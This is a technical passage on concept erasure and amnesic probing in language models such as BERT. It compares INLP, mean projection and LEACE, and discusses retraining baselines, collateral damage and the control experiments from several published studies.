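The masked dependency experiment is effectively this case, because INLP had removed all the information there. Performance rose from 4.67 to 20.46 per cent when the dependency labels were given back, so 20.46 per cent is roughly what the labels achieve by themselves.

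In the non-masked setting, accuracy reached 73.78 per cent with the same kind of labels for text from the same collection. At least 53 of those points must draw on the 30 or more dimensions that INLP left in place. BERT's original output step reached only 7.05 per cent with those dimensions. The 53-point figure is inferred from the published accuracies, and Elazar and colleagues did not test it. It doesn't mean that retraining alone adds 53 points, because the surviving dimensions might narrow the choice to ten words and the label might then settle it. But the surviving dimensions clearly held a lot of information about individual words that the frozen output step could not use.

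The replication by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In their masked experiment, removing dependency labels with INLP left about 335 dimensions. Accuracy was 16.96 per cent after erasure. With gold labels and retraining, it was 61.95 per cent, compared with 20.46 per cent in the original study. Both experiments used the same kind of labels, so the 41-point difference must come mostly from what was left of the representations. These are single runs, though, and the training may have differed in other ways too.

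The repetition also shows that retraining can account for much of a "recovery". After INLP for coarse part of speech, non-masked accuracy was 72.95 per cent. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then had to alter the output step in their code to make room for the labels, which reduced accuracy to 0.49 per cent before any labels were added. With gold labels and retraining, accuracy rose to 96.56 per cent. They report this 96.07-point difference as the improvement, but twelve part-of-speech labels can't account for all of it. A more informative baseline would be the accuracy of the altered output step after retraining without labels.

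### The missing comparisons

Four further experiments would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of retraining. Each would use the same training data and the same number of training steps as the selectivity control.

- **Intact representation, gold labels.** This gives the ceiling, and Elazar and colleagues ran it in the non-masked setting.
- **Erased representation, no labels.** The rise over the erased model's original score is what retraining achieves with the surviving dimensions.
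- **Erased representation, shuffled labels.** BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so 32 new weights for each add roughly a million in total. Labels shuffled token by token leave those weights in place but make them useless, which shows whether the extra capacity matters.
- **Randomly erased representation, gold labels.** The random edit should have the same rank as the real one. It shows how much of any remaining shortfall comes from losing that many dimensions.

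In an example with invented numbers, three networks start with an accuracy of 90 per cent. Erasure reduces accuracy to 60 per cent in networks A and B, and to 30 per cent in network C, where the edit removes many more dimensions.

| Arm (invented accuracies, all after retraining) | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, gold labels | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Erased, no labels | 62 | 88 | 66 |
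| Erased, shuffled labels | 62 | 88 | 66 |
| Erased, gold labels (the selectivity control) | 92 | 92 | 80 |
| Randomly erased, gold labels | 93 | 93 | 81 |

The selectivity control alone gives the same result for A and B, with performance falling from 90 to 60 and then recovering to 92. In A, retraining without labels adds only 2 points and the labels add the other 30, so the missing property seems to account for the damage. In B, retraining without labels adds 28 points and the labels add 4. Most of the information needed for the task was still in B's representations, but the frozen output step did not use it correctly.

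B's result would also cast doubt on the erasure. If a model predicts the right word 88 per cent of the time, it is easy to look up that word's part of speech, whatever a linear probe finds. The arm without labels therefore also tests whether the erasure was complete.

C fails the selectivity control, but the loss of so many dimensions is enough to explain the failure, because a random edit of the same rank leaves nearly the same shortfall, 13 points instead of 14. Elazar and colleagues' reading would be that the edit removed unrelated features coupled with the property. For BERT's dependency labels, nobody knows whether the loss of dimensions is enough to explain the shortfall, because Elazar and colleagues offer both explanations and have no experimental condition that could distinguish them.

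A stricter version of the control would freeze the original 768 weights of each word and train only the part that reads the labels, so the output step couldn't learn a new way to read the surviving dimensions. At the final layer, the control could avoid training altogether by adding back the average removed part for the token's gold label, as with 1.8q in the three-number example. If that restored most of the accuracy, it would be strong evidence that the loss came from removing part-of-speech information. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because BERT may use differences among nouns that the average leaves out but that linguists count as part of speech.

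No published study of amnesic probing appears to run the remaining arms. They would take little compute, because each one trains only the output step. They matter more when the edit is in an earlier layer, because the control then retrains several layers, which have far more capacity to rebuild the information the edit removed.

### Remove and retrain for images

Some methods rank pixels by how much an image classifier supposedly relies on them. Researchers tested these methods by deleting the top-ranked pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. But a classifier may fail on such an image just because it was never trained on images with deleted pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels in every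 training and test image with the average colour, then trained five new classifiers from scratch on the modified images.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their classifier was right 76.68 per cent of the time. When they removed 90 per cent of the pixels at random, the original classifier's accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but new classifiers trained on the same damaged images reached 63.53 per cent. So about 63 of the 76 points lost came from the mismatch between the classifier and the modified images, and 13 from missing information. Three common methods of ranking pixels did no better than random removal on this test, although they had looked effective without retraining.

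This arm has erased input and no labels, and it shows how large the effect of retraining can be. The figure doesn't apply to BERT, because ROAR retrains the whole network and neighbouring pixels are highly redundant.

Recovery also has a different meaning in ROAR. Hooker and colleagues don't restore the information they remove, so recovery counts against its importance. In the selectivity control, recovery is supposed to confirm that the removed property explains the damage. An experimenter who restores the labels and retrains at the same time can't tell which kind of recovery occurred.

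ROAR also changes which model is being studied. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one whose explanation they wanted to test, and their own artificial example shows why this matters. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the answer. When they removed the other twelve first, the accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, while retrained models lost nothing until the informative features began to go. All 16 features shared a common source of noise, so the twelve uninformative ones were useful to the original model for cancelling the noise in the other four. Hooker and colleagues take the result as a point in favour of retraining, but retraining shows that a model could do without the twelve features, which is a fact about the data and not about the original model. Amnesic probing is meant to test the original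 model, so easy recovery without labels would not prove that BERT had no use for what INLP removed.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged another limit, which is that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

Later critics found faults in ROAR's removal step. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a retrained classifier can learn the class from the shape of the deleted area, because the deleted pixels trace the object. A variant of ROAR called ROAD ("remove and debias") hides that shape by filling the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) finds a related leak in ROAR, which comes from pixels that overlap the object but that an explanation method ranks as evidence against the class. INLP avoids this kind of leak because it applies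 the same projection to every token, so the edit carries no information about any particular token's label.

Another criticism does carry over, which is that random deletions of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) randomly removed 90 per cent of each photograph in a collection of bird pictures, using no information about the classifier. Retrained classifiers reached 61.95 per cent accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 5.33 per cent when they formed a single rectangle. Scattered deletion does less damage because neighbouring pixels remain and can substitute for the missing ones.

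Song and colleagues also blurred the importance maps produced by various methods. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, yet it lowered retrained accuracy, which counts as a better score, in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. In the selectivity control, too, recovery after retraining depends on how much redundancy the edit leaves, which can differ between two edits of equal rank. Removing a random subspace of 264 dimensions removes a little of everything, much like removing scattered pixels from an image, while INLP removes whole directions. The model will therefore probably recover more easily after random removal, even if the property isn't the reason for the difference.

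### Retraining after switching off features

SHIFT, a method for changing what a classifier relies on, has an optional retraining step that comes closer to the missing arm without labels. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on representations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by recognising either profession or gender. The researchers found the 67 sparse-autoencoder latents that most affected its decisions, inspected each one, and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. They then trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

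They tested it on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column below gives the share of answers that match the person's gender as coded in training, so 50 per cent means the answers don't depend on gender.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Profession, worst of the four groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents set to zero | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
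| 55 latents set to zero, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Retraining added 4.6 points to profession accuracy although it supplied no new kind of information. That part of the gap to the classifier trained on balanced data evidently came from a mismatch between the classifier and the edited representations, not from a loss of information about profession. The classifier also relied on gender slightly less than before, even though gender still predicted every answer in the retraining data and retraining therefore rewarded using it. This is good evidence that the edit had made gender hard to use. It doesn't show that gender was gone, because the gender column measures the classifier's answers, not what a new probe could find.

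Marks and colleagues report accuracy before and after retraining, with a ceiling for comparison, and they measure the unwanted property alongside the main task. The selectivity control lacks both features. In amnesic probing, the second would mean checking whether the retrained output step had started to use part of speech again. However, the experiment is small, with a model of 70 million parameters and two professions, and it has no arm with randomly chosen latents.

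Later work reuses parts of this design. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with retraining, using autoencoders specialised for a narrow subject, and obtained accuracies of 93.4 per cent for profession and 51.9 per cent for gender. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds the relevant latents by a different method. Like Marks and colleagues, it reports results with and without retraining alongside those of a classifier trained on balanced data. Its profession accuracies are similar to SHIFT's.

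*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark that scores autoencoders on how well they let the experimenter remove gender and keep profession. It describes setting latents to zero in an existing classifier. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses the benchmark, describes training the modified classifier after the removal. If the procedures do differ, their scores aren't comparable, because retraining alone added 4.6 points in Marks and colleagues' experiment, and 13 points for the worst group.

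In research on making language models forget, recovery after retraining is a sign of failure. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) erases a model's knowledge of a concept such as Harry Potter, then fine-tunes the model on a few paragraphs about it. It rates the erasure as more robust if the model can then answer fewer questions about the concept. By that standard, an INLP edit after which BERT recovered without any labels would have been a poor erasure.

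## Was other information damaged?

Even a full recovery with gold labels can't show that the edit left everything else intact. A more direct test is to choose other properties the edit should not affect and measure how well probes can predict them before and after the edit.

### Why probes pick up more than their target

Collateral damage is likely even when the target property is easy to find. A probe will use a correlated feature if this makes it more accurate, and Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it may do so even when the feature adds no accuracy. Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary with the widest possible gap to the nearest training points. Under mild conditions, probes trained with logistic loss approach the same boundary if the classes are separable and training continues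 long enough.

Kumar and colleagues use gender and profession to illustrate the problem. Suppose a representation has two numbers, g and p. The first, g, is positive for women and negative for men. The second, p, is positive for nurses and negative for professors. The numbers below are invented.

| Person | (g, p) before the edit | After erasing gender | Profession according to the sign of the second number |
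|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | undecided |
| Woman, nurse | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | professor |
| Woman, professor | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | professor |
| Man, professor | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | undecided |
| Man, professor | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) | nurse |
| Man, nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | nurse |

The sign of g gives the right gender for all six people, and the nearest points are a distance of 1 from the boundary. The sign of g + p is also right for all six, but the nearest points are √2, or about 1.41, from the boundary. This margin is wider because the two people with the weakest gender signal also have the profession that is more common for their gender. The max-margin probe therefore uses the direction (1, 1), which gives profession and gender equal weight.

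Projecting out this direction gives the third column. Before the edit, a classifier that used only the sign of p got every profession right without using gender. After the edit, it labels every woman a professor and every man a nurse, except when p is zero and it can't decide. Someone using amnesic probing would see a large drop in accuracy and wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using gender, when the edit made its answers depend on gender.

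Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing. Each round also shortens the representations, unless its direction lies in the space already removed, so enough rounds can delete everything.

### Erasing a property that a classifier never used

Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on classifiers that had no way of using the target property. In one case, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" or "never". They trained the classifier only on examples with the same value of the property, then froze it and used INLP to erase the property from its representations. If INLP had removed only that property, the classifier's accuracy would have stayed the same.

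The researchers varied κ, the share of examples on which the task label and the property label agree, in the data that INLP used. A κ of 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect correlation. For contradictions, accuracy fell to chance at every κ above 0.5. In two collections of tweets, where they erased the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60 per cent.

They also used artificial text in which the task was to detect number words and the property was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50 per cent at every κ, and sooner at higher values. The correlation can hardly explain the fall at κ = 0.5, so running many rounds must also cause damage. A random-direction control measures this kind of damage.

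Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. At κ = 0.8, accuracy on the artificial text began to drop around the seventh round. By then, INLP had made the classifier more dependent on sentence length, the property it was supposed to erase. Changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing will falsely indicate that a model uses a property. Their experiments show that this can happen, and happens easily when the labels are correlated. How often it happens in a given study depends on which other properties the edit damages, and researchers can measure that damage.

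### Scoring the target and a bystander together

Canby and colleagues tested this on BERT's choice of verb. Their edits target the number (singular or plural) of the subject, such as "boy" in "the boy with the keys ___ the door", and should preserve the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys". They took more than a million sentences from Wikipedia and used 40 per cent to train the probes on which the edits are based, 40 per cent to train the validation probes and 20 per cent for testing.

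The number of the subject and the number of the nearby noun are correlated in ordinary text. In the test set, the subject is singular in about 76 per cent of sentences where the nearby noun is singular, and in about 56 per cent where it is plural. A validation probe for "keys" trained on such text might partly rely on the number of "boy", and an edit that changed only the number of "boy" would then appear to damage "keys". Canby and colleagues therefore subsampled the validation probes' training data until the two properties were independent. They left the correlation in the data used for the edits because researchers can't always remove it.

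They use the formulas given earlier for selectivity, 1 − δ/m, and for the completeness of a removal, 1 − (k/(k−1))δ, with δ as the total variation distance. For a replacement, completeness is 1 − δ, where δ is the distance between the validation probe's output and a distribution that gives the new value a probability of 1. Completeness therefore equals the probability that the probe assigns to the new value.

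Canby and colleagues combine completeness C and selectivity S into a score called reliability, the harmonic mean 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that changes nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness near 0, so its reliability is near 0, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.5.

They tested two removal methods, INLP and RLACE, and four methods that replace "singular" with "plural" or the reverse. One replacement method, AlterRep, uses INLP's classifiers but moves the representation across their boundaries instead of onto them. In the three-number network from earlier, the noun (2, 1, 3) has a score of 2. Removal turns it into (0.8, −0.6, 3), with a score of 0, while an AlterRep-style edit can turn it into (−0.4, −2.2, 3), with a score of −2, which the probe classifies as a verb. The other three replacement methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, come from research on fooling classifiers.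 Each trains a nonlinear probe and uses it to find small changes to the representation that make the probe predict the new value.

These are the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
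| AutoAttack | nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method achieved both full completeness and full selectivity. Each method has a setting for the strength of the edit, such as the number of directions removed, and raising it generally increased completeness but reduced selectivity. A single pair of scores therefore describes a method at only one strength, and a fair comparison of two methods requires their scores across the range of strengths.

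### Reading the selectivity score

Selectivity is at least 0.5 even when an edit destroys all evidence of the grammatical number of "keys", so a selectivity of 0.78 doesn't mean that 78 per cent of the information survived. If the validation probe gives the more likely number a probability of p before such an edit, it gives each number a probability of 0.5 afterwards. The distance is then p − 0.5 and the largest possible distance, m, is p, so selectivity is 0.5/p, which is never below 0.5. The nonlinear methods scored below 0.5, which suggests that they often pushed the number of "keys" towards the opposite value.

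The validation probe for "keys" was also right only 88.4 per cent of the time, compared with 99.4 per cent for the subject. Since 81.5 per cent of the nearby nouns in the test set are singular, always answering "singular" would do almost as well, so the probe may miss damage. It would help to report the selectivity of an edit that replaces every representation with the average one. That edit removes all the information, so its score would provide a reference point for total loss.

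### Replacing a value or deleting it

Canby and colleagues conclude that replacing a value is more reliable than deleting it, and that removal may not be an effective approach to this kind of experiment. INLP and AlterRep make a good comparison because they use the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues say the difference in reliability arises because a representation with number erased corresponds to no real input, while one with number replaced corresponds to an ordinary phrase such as "the boys with the keys".

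Replacement also has the advantage that it can move the model's answers in a predicted direction. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6 per cent of the time. At most strengths of AlterRep, its accuracy fell by nearly 100 points, so it chose the wrong form almost every time. Just breaking the representation would more likely have left accuracy near 50 per cent. This is strong evidence that BERT uses the subject's number, and a deletion couldn't have provided it.

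INLP and RLACE, the two removal methods, score low on reliability only because they score low on completeness. Canby and colleagues measure completeness with frozen probes and a uniform target, which is a disputable choice for removals. The two methods scored best on selectivity. Canby and colleagues say that the most serious limitations of this kind of experiment generally apply only to removal, but their scores don't support this for collateral damage, Kumar and colleagues' main complaint. Replacement is also less convenient for properties with many values. For example, a word with one of 41 dependency labels has 40 possible replacement labels, many of which wouldn't fit the sentence.

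The ranking of the replacement methods depended on the layer. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while INLP and RLACE came last in nearly all layers. PGD and FGSM achieved the best balance, in layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode the relevant information nonlinearly at first and more linearly near the output, where a linear step has to use it. A linear edit that works well at the final layer may therefore work poorly in earlier layers.

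These results come from one model and two properties with two values each. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scores to two other language models, using sentences from the same collection. AlterRep had higher reliability than FGSM in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.77 versus 0.42) but lower reliability in Pythia-70M (0.49 versus 0.61). In Pythia, AlterRep replaced the subject's grammatical number almost perfectly, but its selectivity was only 0.32.

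Their own method did better, with 0.87 and 0.89. It shifts the representation, without using a probe, to raise the model's score for the desired verb and lower its score for the original one. But a changed output isn't evidence that the model uses grammatical number if the edit was designed to change the output. Khorasani and colleagues tested no removal methods, so the evidence against removal still comes only from BERT.

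### Comparing erasers at equal damage

Researchers can fix the permitted damage and compare how much of the target survives, instead of combining the two measures into one score. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) set limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 percentage points on the loss of accuracy for a control concept, a property that should survive, such as profession when gender is erased from biographies. They measured leakage as the accuracy of a newly trained nonlinear probe for the target, minus the share of the most common class. For methods that work in steps, they chose the step with the least leakage among those within the limit.

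The eraser, also called MANCE, repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each representation to weaken the probe's signal, but only along directions in which similar unedited representations vary. This restriction is meant to keep the edited representations looking natural, so that they retain more of their other information. A variant, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a projection that reduces differences in covariance between the classes.

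They tested 39 settings, pairing each of 13 language models with each of three target properties (gender, sycophancy and safety). The unrestricted version in the table below is MANCE++ without the limit on directions but with a similar average step size.

| Method | Mean leakage with at most 1 point of damage (settings within the limit) | Mean leakage with at most 5 points of damage (settings within the limit) |
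|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
| Unrestricted version | 5.7 (20) | 10.0 (32) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

Each mean covers only the settings in which the method stayed within the limit, and the number of these settings is given in brackets. For the unrestricted version, mean leakage rises when more damage is allowed because 12 harder settings enter the average. Avitan and colleagues also tested Obliviator, but they give conflicting counts of the settings within the one-point limit, 13 in one table and all 39 in another.

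A limit of one point is also small for this amount of data, because an accuracy near 50 per cent on 2,400 test examples has a standard error of about one point. Measuring the same examples before and after the edit reduces the uncertainty, but choosing the best step on those examples favours methods with many steps.

### Asking the model instead of a probe

Probes can detect damage to information that the model never uses. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead puts its test questions to the model itself. It is a benchmark for interchange interventions, which replace part of a representation with the corresponding part from another input. The model therefore computed every inserted value from real text, though the combination of inserted and original values may be new.

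Suppose a researcher thinks a subspace encodes a city's continent. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the subspace's value with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". After the same replacement, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of answers that change as intended, and the Iso score is the share of other answers that stay the same. The final score is their average.

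Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Replacing the whole representation scored 40.5 per cent on entities not used to find the subspaces. Subspaces found with RLACE's training method scored 48.8 per cent, and the best method, which trains a subspace for both Cause and Iso at once, scored 60.1 per cent. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, the same trade-off that Canby and colleagues found in BERT.

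A city's language and continent were separable, but none of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. The methods had different training objectives, so Llama2-7B may well encode these pairs together. Changing one attribute along with the other may not always be damage, either. If an edit changes Paris's country to Japan and the model then gives Japanese as the city's language, that answer is sensible, but RAVEL counts it as an error.

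### Which properties to check

The choice of control properties can determine the result. Avitan and colleagues also erased each of 40 attributes from representations of celebrity photographs, using either the five most correlated attributes or the five least correlated ones as controls. For the attribute "male", the most correlated attribute was wearing lipstick, with an absolute correlation of about 0.80. MANCE++ stayed within the damage limit for 39 or 40 attributes when the controls were weakly correlated, but for only 19 or 34 when they were strongly correlated, depending on the limit.

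A study that tests only properties unrelated to the target will therefore make an edit seem less damaging than it is. The most useful properties to check are those that correlate with the target in the data used to build the edit, and those that the main task is likely to need. For part of speech in BERT, sentence position and word identity would be obvious choices. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only the control concepts they listed, and any test based on such a list has the same limit.

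Kumar and colleagues' clean classifier is a useful supplement because it needs no list. If a model can't have learned to use the target, any drop in its performance is collateral damage, whatever information was lost. Researchers could erase tense from the inference models that Ravichander and colleagues trained only on past-tense sentences, then check whether the models get worse. But this shows only whether an eraser harms that model on that task, and the same eraser may do different damage in other models or tasks.

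### Properties that go together in the world

When two properties are strongly correlated in the population, removing information about one unavoidably damages information about the other. Suppose half of a group are women, 90 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a professor. If an edited representation contains no information about gender, any classifier that reads it must predict "nurse" for the same share of women and men. If it predicts "nurse" for half of each, it can be right about at most 60 per cent of the women: the 50 per cent it labels nurses and the 10 per cent who are professors. The same limit applies to the men. A classifier that was always right before the edit can be right at most 60 per cent of the time afterwards, however precise the eraser is.

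Avitan and colleagues found that removing gender did some damage to profession information, but much less, presumably because the two are less closely linked in their data. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of 13 models when it was allowed to lose at most one point of profession accuracy, and in 12 of 13 when it was allowed to lose up to five.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces a partial remedy called SPLICE. It uses a projection P that satisfies PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy, where Σ_xz is the covariance of the representation with gender and Σ_xy is its covariance with profession. For example, if Σ_xz is (1, 0.4) and Σ_xy is (0.4, 1), an orthogonal projection that removes the gender direction changes the profession covariance to about (−0.29, 0.72), whereas SPLICE leaves it at (0.4, 1). If the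 two covariances pointed in the same direction, no projection could meet both conditions.

SPLICE preserves no more linear information than other projections that remove the same directions. Holstege and colleagues prove that if researchers retrain a linear classifier afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), its predictions are the same whichever of these projections they used. SPLICE does change where the surviving information ends up, which matters in amnesic probing because the later layers stay frozen. Preserving the covariance also doesn't guarantee preserving accuracy. A linear classifier that still predicted every profession correctly would also predict gender better than chance, which the first condition rules out.

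Amnesic probing may not need to make gender unpredictable, though. To test whether the model uses gender itself, it is enough to remove the features that would change if only the person's gender changed. Kumar and colleagues obtain a cleaner probe by training it on examples that all have the same task label. In the six-person example, a gender probe trained only on the nurses can't benefit from p, so it learns to use g alone, and projecting out g leaves every profession intact.

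A new probe fitted to all six people could still use profession to predict gender correctly for four of them. That wouldn't show that the edit had failed, because profession alone predicts gender that well. The baseline for the refitted probe should therefore be the accuracy achievable from the preserved property alone, rather than chance. The method requires researchers to know which correlated property to hold constant and to have labels for it.

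## Do more precise removal methods pass the controls?

INLP deletes hundreds of dimensions from BERT's representations, but the class means of the properties in the BERT experiments differ along at most 44 dimensions. By the equal-means theorem, removing these differences is enough to prevent any linear probe from recovering the property. Mean projection and LEACE remove only these differences, so they should do less damage to the rest of the representation.

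### Mean projection

For each class i, mean projection computes the direction

wᵢ = μᵢ − μ₋ᵢ,

where μᵢ is the average representation of the tokens in class i and μ₋ᵢ is the average of all the other tokens. It then projects out all of these directions in one step. With k classes there are k directions, but they span only the dimensions along which the class means differ, of which there are at most k − 1. There are no rounds and no stopping rule, so the size of the edit is known in advance.

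*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* compares mean projection with INLP for removing gender from word vectors. One mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6 per cent, which INLP took 14 rounds to match. Mean projection also disturbed the space less. It changed 8 of 120 nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, while INLP changed 43.

The same experiments suggest that INLP's later rounds mostly just remove dimensions. On SimLex-999, a collection of word pairs with human similarity ratings, 35 rounds of INLP raised the correlation between the vectors and the ratings from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when the linear classifier was already doing little better than guessing. Mean projection alone gave a correlation of 0.385, but following it with 34 random projections gave 0.478 on average over 500 runs, so the improvement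 evidently had little to do with gender.

### How LEACE works

LEACE looks for the smallest edit that does the job. Among all edits of the form Px + b that leave no covariance between the representation and the labels, it picks the one that moves the representations least, in mean squared distance. The solution in *LEACE* is

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean representation and W is the whitening matrix, which is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ (or a pseudoinverse, if Σ has no inverse). W⁺ undoes the whitening. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_xz, where Σ_xz is the covariance between the representation and the labels. Step by step:

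1. Subtract the mean and multiply by W. The data now have the same variance in every direction, and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Use Π to pick out the part that lies in the directions correlated with the labels.
3. Multiply that part by W⁺ to return it to the original scale.
4. Subtract the result from x.

Whitening matters because the coordinates of a representation are usually correlated. An orthogonal projection does not account for this, so it deletes information that the remaining coordinates could have predicted. In whitened data, orthogonal directions are uncorrelated, so LEACE can replace each coordinate with its best linear prediction from features uncorrelated with the property.

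An example in *LEACE* shows how the method differs from mean projection. Let the property Z and the first coordinate h₁ each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let h₂ = h₁ + Z. The class means differ only in h₂. Mean projection sets h₂ to 0, which moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE sets h₂ to h₁, the best estimate of h₂ without knowing Z, which moves them by a mean squared distance of 1. Both edits remove all information about Z, but LEACE keeps the part of h₂ that comes from h₁, so later layers that use h₂ still receive it.

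The two methods generally delete the same linear information, because the columns of Σ_xz and the directions that mean projection removes both point along the differences between the class means and the overall mean. A retrained linear classifier can therefore do equally well after either edit, as with other projections that remove the same directions, but a frozen layer can't adapt.

### Both controls on all three methods

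Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the random-direction and selectivity controls on INLP, mean projection and LEACE, using the same BERT model as Elazar and colleagues. They tested dependency labels and the two part-of-speech properties, because the data for the other three properties were not available. For each method, the random-direction control removed as many directions as the real edit. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in per cent, with non-masked first and masked second. Before any edit, accuracy was 94.12 non-masked and 56.98 masked.

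| Property and method | Directions removed | After real removal | After random removal | With gold labels and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency, INLP | 779 / 738 | 8.74 / 16.96 | 4.67 / 9.24 | 87.06 / 61.95 |
| Dependency, mean projection | 41 / 41 | 79.49 / 44.61 | 93.98 / 56.70 | 96.75 / 64.72 |
| Dependency, LEACE | 41 / 41 | 86.82 / 48.20 | 93.71 / 56.54 | 96.58 / 64.41 |
| Fine part of speech, INLP | 765 / 900 | 14.60 / 13.94 | 4.86 / 4.67 | 92.23 / 63.97 |
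| Fine part of speech, mean projection | 45 / 45 | 65.39 / 34.20 | 93.85 / 56.69 | 96.81 / 66.95 |
| Fine part of speech, LEACE | 45 / 45 | 70.96 / 37.60 | 94.01 / 56.58 | 96.83 / 66.80 |
| Coarse part of speech, INLP | 240 / 240 | 72.95 / 33.29 | 90.21 / 54.29 | 96.56 / 64.63 |
| Coarse part of speech, mean projection | 12 / 12 | 86.87 / 48.56 | 94.05 / 56.87 | 96.80 / 65.09 |
| Coarse part of speech, LEACE | 12 / 12 | 90.18 / 50.44 | 93.95 / 56.74 | 96.79 / 64.78 |

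Mean projection and LEACE passed the random control every time. INLP passed it only for coarse part of speech. For the other two properties, removing random directions did more harm than INLP in both settings.

INLP, mean projection and LEACE removed the target information about equally well. For non-masked dependency labels, refitted linear probes scored 9.73 per cent after INLP and 14.33 per cent after either of the other methods, compared with 11.44 per cent for always guessing the most common class. For fine part of speech, they scored 10.79 per cent after INLP, 16.66 per cent after mean projection and 16.28 per cent after LEACE, compared with 13.22 per cent for the most common class. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe mean projection and LEACE as removing the target more effectively, but these figures don't show that.

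### Why random directions did more harm than INLP

The random control for dependency labels used 779 directions in a space with 768 dimensions, so it removed every dimension and accuracy fell to the floor of 4.67 per cent. For fine part of speech, the random control left 3 dimensions. INLP left far more because its directions overlap, as the rank measurements in the appendix show.

| Property and setting | Directions counted | Dimensions left by INLP | Dimensions left by random removal |
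|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency, non-masked | 779 | 110 | 0 |
| Fine part of speech, non-masked | 765 | 122 | 3 |
| Coarse part of speech, non-masked | 240 | 541 | 528 |
| Dependency, masked | 738 | 335 | 30 |
| Fine part of speech, masked | 900 | 320 | 0 |
| Coarse part of speech, masked | 240 | 550 | 528 |

The INLP column is the measured rank before the edit minus the published drop, and the last column is derived from the number of random directions. The two edits are close in size only for coarse part of speech, the only property for which INLP passed.

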